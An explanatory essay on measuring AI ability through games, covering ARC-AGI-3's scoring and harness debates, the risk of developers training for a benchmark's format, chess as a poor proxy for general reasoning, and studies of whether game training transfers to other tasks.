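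Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice the baseline number of actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or 32%, although it finished four of the five levels. The overall score is the average across games.

In the original rules, the baseline was the second-best of the ten or so human players, and the score for a level could not exceed 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in spring 2026. In at least one level, an early guess could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so a single lucky player could set an unfair baseline. The baseline is now the median among the people who finished the level. The limit for a level is now 115%, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly weak result on another.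 For example, a player who is well ahead of the baseline on four levels but uses 25% more actions than the baseline on the fifth would have scored 88% under the old limit and scores 98% under the new one. (The printed formula squares 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the text of the paper gives 115%.) The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. They may explain why The Decoder reported a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, while the April paper gives 0.50%.

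### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, several models scored above 97%. The scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's reports on individual models, and Faisal's article on the year's competition, *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

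| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness was used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the figure for the standard harness is lower, which suggests that the 97.7% comes from the provider's settings.

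TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two conditions, a mistake it says TNW's own launch coverage made. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

The harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by about two with the providers' settings. Smaller and cheaper models are far behind in either case. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November, although it scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series.

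### What each harness measures

The dispute over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to two features of the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its short visible notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids, while a person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level alone of one public game.

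OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning between actions and one that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. These scores are not comparable with the semi-private scores because the public games are easier.

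François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but said it was fair to use general settings available to any customer, provided that companies report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness and the provider's settings. The standard harness compares models that each have the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra did this well, inventing a shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record a planned series of moves. The provider's settings show how well a model plays when it can use the memory features its developer built.

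The scores at different effort settings suggest that memory was the main obstacle for GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. When it could keep its reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none". A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game again at every turn, and more effort only partly makes up for that.

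The provider's settings are more sensible for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their earlier thinking, and keeping a model's reasoning gives it no extra information about the game. But GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, since it gives them all the same interface.

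In a third condition, the harness lets the model run code. With one such harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs to find a route through a maze, fight its guards and predict their patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program.

### A harness that worked on one game

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses. The researchers could see only three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) while building them. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University lets the model run code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of TR87 and 0% on BP35. Without it, the model scored 0% on both.

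ARC Prize concluded that success on games the researchers had seen doesn't carry over to new ones, but its example of TR87 and BP35 doesn't clearly support this. TR87 isn't among the three games the researchers are said to have worked from, so the harness may have transferred to one new game and failed on another. BP35 is also much harder, with only two of 14 people finishing it compared with six of 12 for TR87, so the 0% on BP35 may reflect difficulty as well as novelty. ARC Prize also found a sharp split in scores between the three games and the rest of the public set, which is stronger evidence.

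### Smaller gains on a private test

Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning, but Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so the gain may also have come from training on similar games.

Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, offered a check on the ARC-AGI-3 result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the benchmark's creator, Guanghan Ning, measured Opus 5 at 43.4, a statistical tie with Anthropic's earlier Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

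Ning thought this fitted training on games of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its much lower total. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were real and fairly broad, though smaller. Both results are consistent with a model that improved in general and improved more on the kind of game that developers had most reason to practise. Separating general improvement from the effect of practice would require detailed scores on many unfamiliar games.

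### Training for the format

Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on millions of similar ones, as Tang did with chess puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could have happened with the foundation's two earlier tests, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A developer can have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. If the practice puzzles cover the format densely enough, a secret puzzle will usually resemble one the model has already solved.

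The foundation found a sign of such exposure when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. This shows that the model was exposed to the format in training, but not that Google deliberately trained for it.

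According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% in the 2026 competition on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series. The previous year's winning score was about 24%. A network that small can't have much general knowledge, so most of its skill must come from training specialised for this kind of puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for, because the private games are deliberately different from the public ones and the player still has to discover each game's rules. But all the games use the same grid and the same few actions, and they behave predictably. A model could learn from thousands of similar games to press each key once, watch what moves and look for a matching shape. That would be a real skill at learning new games of this type, and a score near 100% is good evidence of it. The skill would help less in a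 game with hidden information, an opponent or rules in English.

An evaluator can look for this kind of preparation by keeping a second test in a different, unpublished format, as Ning did with Witness. If a new model gains 40 points on the public format and 5 on the private one, most of the gain is probably specific to the public format, provided that the two tests are about equally hard and neither score is near its maximum. If the model gains similar amounts on both, targeted training is a less likely explanation. The private test should stay out of leaderboards that developers compete on, because developers can train for a secret format once they know its general type.

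## What a result in one game shows about general ability

A private test in an unfamiliar format can show whether a model's skill at small grid games carries over to other small games. People have often hoped to learn much more from a game. For decades, computer scientists expected a machine good at chess to reveal how thinking works.

### Why chess did not explain thinking

Shannon chose chess in 1950 because its rules are exact and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard for a machine. He predicted that a good chess program would force people either to accept "mechanized thinking" or to narrow their idea of thinking (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, were more hopeful in 1958 and thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated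 to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, called the game the drosophila, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Geneticists used fruit flies, which are cheap to keep and breed in about two weeks, to learn how heredity works in general. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought Kronrod was right to hope that chess could do the same for his field, but was disappointed that computer chess had become more of a sport than a science. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes his comparison with what genetics would have been like if geneticists had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them.

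Chess was a poor test of general ability because programs could play it well using methods that did little else. Deep Blue's special chips and handwritten evaluation function were useless for anything but chess. Ensmenger argues that the success of deep search also drew researchers away from more general methods, and that computer chess produced few theoretical insights.

Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected to the statement on IBM's own web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, which he considered inaccurate and harmful to the field. He has a point, since search is a general method and alpha-beta search later won at Arimaa too. But Deep Blue's knowledge was all about chess. The early hope that strong chess play would show general ability rested on the faulty inference that a machine must think hard to play chess well because people do.

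### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet turned this problem into a general argument in 2019. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's team did, or by supplying practice, as AlphaZero's did with millions of games. The score then says little about the system's ability to handle anything new. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is

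efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the system couldn't have taken from its training examples. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full formula averages the result over all the tasks in a chosen range, so learning one game quickly isn't enough to show general ability.

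Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, so they would get the same score on a test of playing strength. The generalisation difficulty is 20 units for both. One started with 30 units of relevant knowledge and took in 70 from practice, so its efficiency is 20/100, or 0.2. The other started with 5 units and took in 15, so its efficiency is 20/20, or 1.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that does a job, and no general method can find that program. Developers of language models also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a model already knew. ARC-AGI-3's score, which counts actions, is a workable substitute for the experience term, but it leaves out everything the model learned before the test.

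*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, including Chollet, 2025) points out that systems with superhuman scores in Go or Atari games typically trained for millions or billions of steps in an environment that never changed. It recommends that evaluators measure the learning itself: how quickly a system works out a new game's hidden rules, whether it copes when those rules change, and whether one game helps it learn the next.

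One objection is that users care about a system's skill, regardless of how the system acquired it. Someone who wants a chess game analysed should use Stockfish, even though it can't learn checkers. ARC Prize accepts that automating valuable work is a useful goal but considers it the wrong measure of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence.

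The objection is right about fixed tasks but weaker when the work changes, because a developer can build in skill only at tasks that somebody foresaw. How much this matters depends on how many of the users' tasks were foreseen. A general model already trained on nearly everything its users ask for may serve them better than a fast learner that starts from nothing, even if Chollet's formula ranks the general model lower.

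### What must hold before a chess score measures planning

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A chess rating measures skill at chess, but treating it as a measure of planning requires several further assumptions, each of which could be wrong.

An evaluator who uses a game to measure planning has to define planning, for instance as choosing a move because of what will follow several moves later. A high score should then be hard to get without planning. Chess ratings meet this condition poorly, because the Leela network plays at close to superhuman strength in a single pass, with no search. The network may look ahead internally, but we can't tell from its rating. Positions in which the right move looks bad until several moves later are better evidence than whole games. Networks of this kind miss many mates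 in four, although they are far stronger than most people.

Differences in score should come from differences in planning ability. Language models can also lose chess games because they write moves incorrectly, lose track of the board or run out of time. Gemini 3 Flash's rating rose sharply when testers let it reason for longer. If planning is the ability to look ahead when given time, this is a reason to compare models at several reasoning settings.

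Tests of the same ability should give similar results. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers, all game specialists or enthusiasts, to rate how much each game in Game Arena requires each of six abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average ratings for planning were 4.93 for chess, 4.67 for Lines of Action, 4.50 for Four in a Row and 4.40 for checkers. If the researchers are right, a model that plans well should do well at all four.

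Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't fit this pattern. In their games against each other, Opus 5 won 4–0 at checkers, 8–2 at Four in a Row and 14–3 with one draw at Lines of Action, but lost all eight games of chess. A difference in planning ability can't explain both the wins and the chess losses. Opus 5 wrote between 1.7 and 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the three match-ups it won, but only 1.1 times as much in chess, so the amount of thinking each model does by default may explain part of the difference. Some match-ups also had very few games.

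Chess skill is a weak measure of reasoning, even in people. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled studies of players and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability, which is too weak to justify choosing a mathematician or a manager by how well they play.

### How the rankings change from game to game

In Game Arena's February 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro led at chess but lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, where GPT-5.2 came first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues concluded that strength was not consistent across games. The rank correlation between the two games, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for the ten models that played both. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderately strong correlation.

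The poker statistics suggest that Gemini 3 Pro lost because it played too cautiously. In two-player poker, the forced bets come round so often that a player has to contest most hands. GPT-5.2 chose to put money into 96% of its hands and Gemini into only 55%. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, Gemini folded its big blind 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Such caution would lose money even if the model judged probabilities well. A general weakness with hidden information is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini was in the top tier at Werewolf, another game with hidden information.

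The larger field of November 2026 contains more extreme cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash was sixth of 39 models at chess and last of 28 at poker. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played, second in two, and last of 39 at Dots and Boxes, in which players draw lines to complete squares. That failure probably comes from how the model handles Dots and Boxes, since it did so well at other games that demand planning.

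However, the rankings are far from unrelated. The ratings that Plomecka and colleagues published give these rank correlations with chess for five of the other games:

| Game | Planning demand, 0–5 | Models | Rank correlation with chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Association | 1.22 | 37 | 0.79 |
| Checkers | 4.40 | 39 | 0.66 |
| Lines of Action | 4.67 | 39 | 0.63 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 39 | 0.43 |
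| Poker | 2.93 | 28 | 0.34 |

All five correlations are positive, which suggests that something common to the games affects the results, but it doesn't look like planning. In Word Association, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to. This takes little planning, yet the game's ranking is closer to the chess ranking than those of the three board games. The gap between 0.79 and 0.66 could be chance, but if chess scores mainly measured planning, the board games should match the chess ranking clearly better than Word Association does.

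Question-and-answer benchmarks provide stronger evidence of a common factor. David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 open language models in 2023 and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation between them. This means that the scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't explain why. Larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so the factor may reflect how much data and computation went into training. Many of the models were also modified copies of one another, so the sample contains fewer than 1,232 independent results.

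The skill profiles that Plomecka and colleagues built for each model are useful for choosing a varied set of games, but they are weak evidence about what a model can do elsewhere. The researchers multiplied a model's results in each game by their ratings of that game's demands, then averaged over games. This method assumes that the ratings are correct, so it can't test whether they are. Only three people rated Lines of Action and four rated Dark Hex. In the profiles, Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top for all six abilities, although it came last in a game that the researchers rated 4 out of 5 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning.

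### Does training on games improve other reasoning?

If games and other tasks draw on the same ability, practice at games should improve results elsewhere. Two experiments from 2025 found that it did. In one of them, *Logic-RL*, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Its scores rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. These are relative gains, and small models solve few AIME problems to begin with, so the 125% gain may amount to a handful of extra problems.

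In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model by having it play simple games against itself, including a version of poker with only three cards. They reported gains of 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although the games contained no mathematics problems.

Neither result proves that reasoning learned in games caused the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, also from 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on 500 problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The training seems to have brought out habits that the model already had, such as working through a problem in a style that suits it. The effect was much weaker in other families of models, but the models in *SPIRAL* and *Logic-RL* belong to the same Qwen family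 as Shao's, so the same thing could have happened there.

Studies of people have a similar weakness. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on chess lessons for schoolchildren and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation in academic and cognitive skills. Hardly any of them compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so attention and novelty may account for more of the gain than chess does.

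In other results, skill didn't transfer far beyond the training. The copy of the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles became weaker in full games, so the training didn't even carry over to the rest of chess. Inkling 2 Small did very well on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles come with worked examples, but very badly on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules.

A convincing transfer experiment would train one copy of a model on games, a second for just as long on something else, and a third with random rewards. If the copy trained on games improved more than the other two on several tests that its developers hadn't chosen in advance, the extra improvement could be attributed to the games. The experiment should also start from a strong model, because weak models have more flaws that any kind of training could fix.

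### Strong at proof, weak at chess

A poor game score can mislead as much as a good one. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes the proofs that OpenAI released on October 6. One AI proof, accompanied by a version in Lean, established the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

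General models still play chess poorly compared with Stockfish. GPT-6 Astra's rating is hundreds of points below a typical FIDE Master's, and no FIDE Master has a realistic chance against Stockfish. The OpenAI system that found the proofs may not be the one that played chess, but anyone who had judged the reasoning of OpenAI's models by their chess would have badly underestimated it.

A mistake does more harm in chess than in formal proof. A prover can make many attempts, and Lean identifies any that succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts produce at least one success 99.3% of the time. A chess player gets one attempt at each move and can't take it back. A player with a 1% chance of a serious blunder on each of 40 moves gets through a game without one only 67% of the time. A model that has many good ideas but makes occasional careless mistakes will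 therefore look much better at proof than at chess.

A weak chess score may reflect a lack of chess training. Chess engines learn from millions of games or billions of scored positions, and a developer of a general model has little reason to spend as much on chess as on mathematics or programming. "On the Measure of Intelligence" (Chollet, 2019) argues that enough training data can produce high skill at a task without general ability. Before taking a weak score as evidence of weak reasoning, an evaluator should check that the model's moves are legal, that it has the full position and enough time, and that it also does badly at unrelated tasks.

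### The evidence each claim needs

Results from one game are enough to support the claim that a system plays that game well. The evaluator should have the system play a few hundred games against opponents of measured strength, and report the harness and the computing budget. If someone could gain by exploiting a weakness in the system, a trained attacker should also play against it. Chollet's argument doesn't affect this claim, because the claim doesn't depend on how the system acquired its skill.

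To show that a system can learn games of a certain kind, the evaluator needs several games that its developers haven't seen, in more than one format. People should play the same games with the same instructions and amount of practice as the system. Scores over repeated attempts are more useful than the final score because they distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that was good at the start. The evaluator can also change a rule halfway through. A system that has understood the game should recover within a few moves, while one that relies on familiar patterns will probably keep playing by the old rule.

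Showing that a system reasons well in general requires evidence from outside games. Ying and colleagues, who built the AI GameStore benchmark, argue that a representative sample of all the games people invent would come close to testing general ability, because people design games to practise the skills that life requires. They acknowledge that their own 100 games cover only casual digital ones. A broad sample would be far better than chess alone, but to generalize from it we would still have to assume that games and work demand the same abilities.

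An evaluator can test whether game scores reflect general ability. They could use the scores of a few dozen models to predict how the models will rank at scheduling, debugging or proving theorems, and publish the predictions before running those tests. These predictions should be more accurate than ones based only on each model's release date and price. If they aren't, the game scores add no predictive value beyond release date and price.
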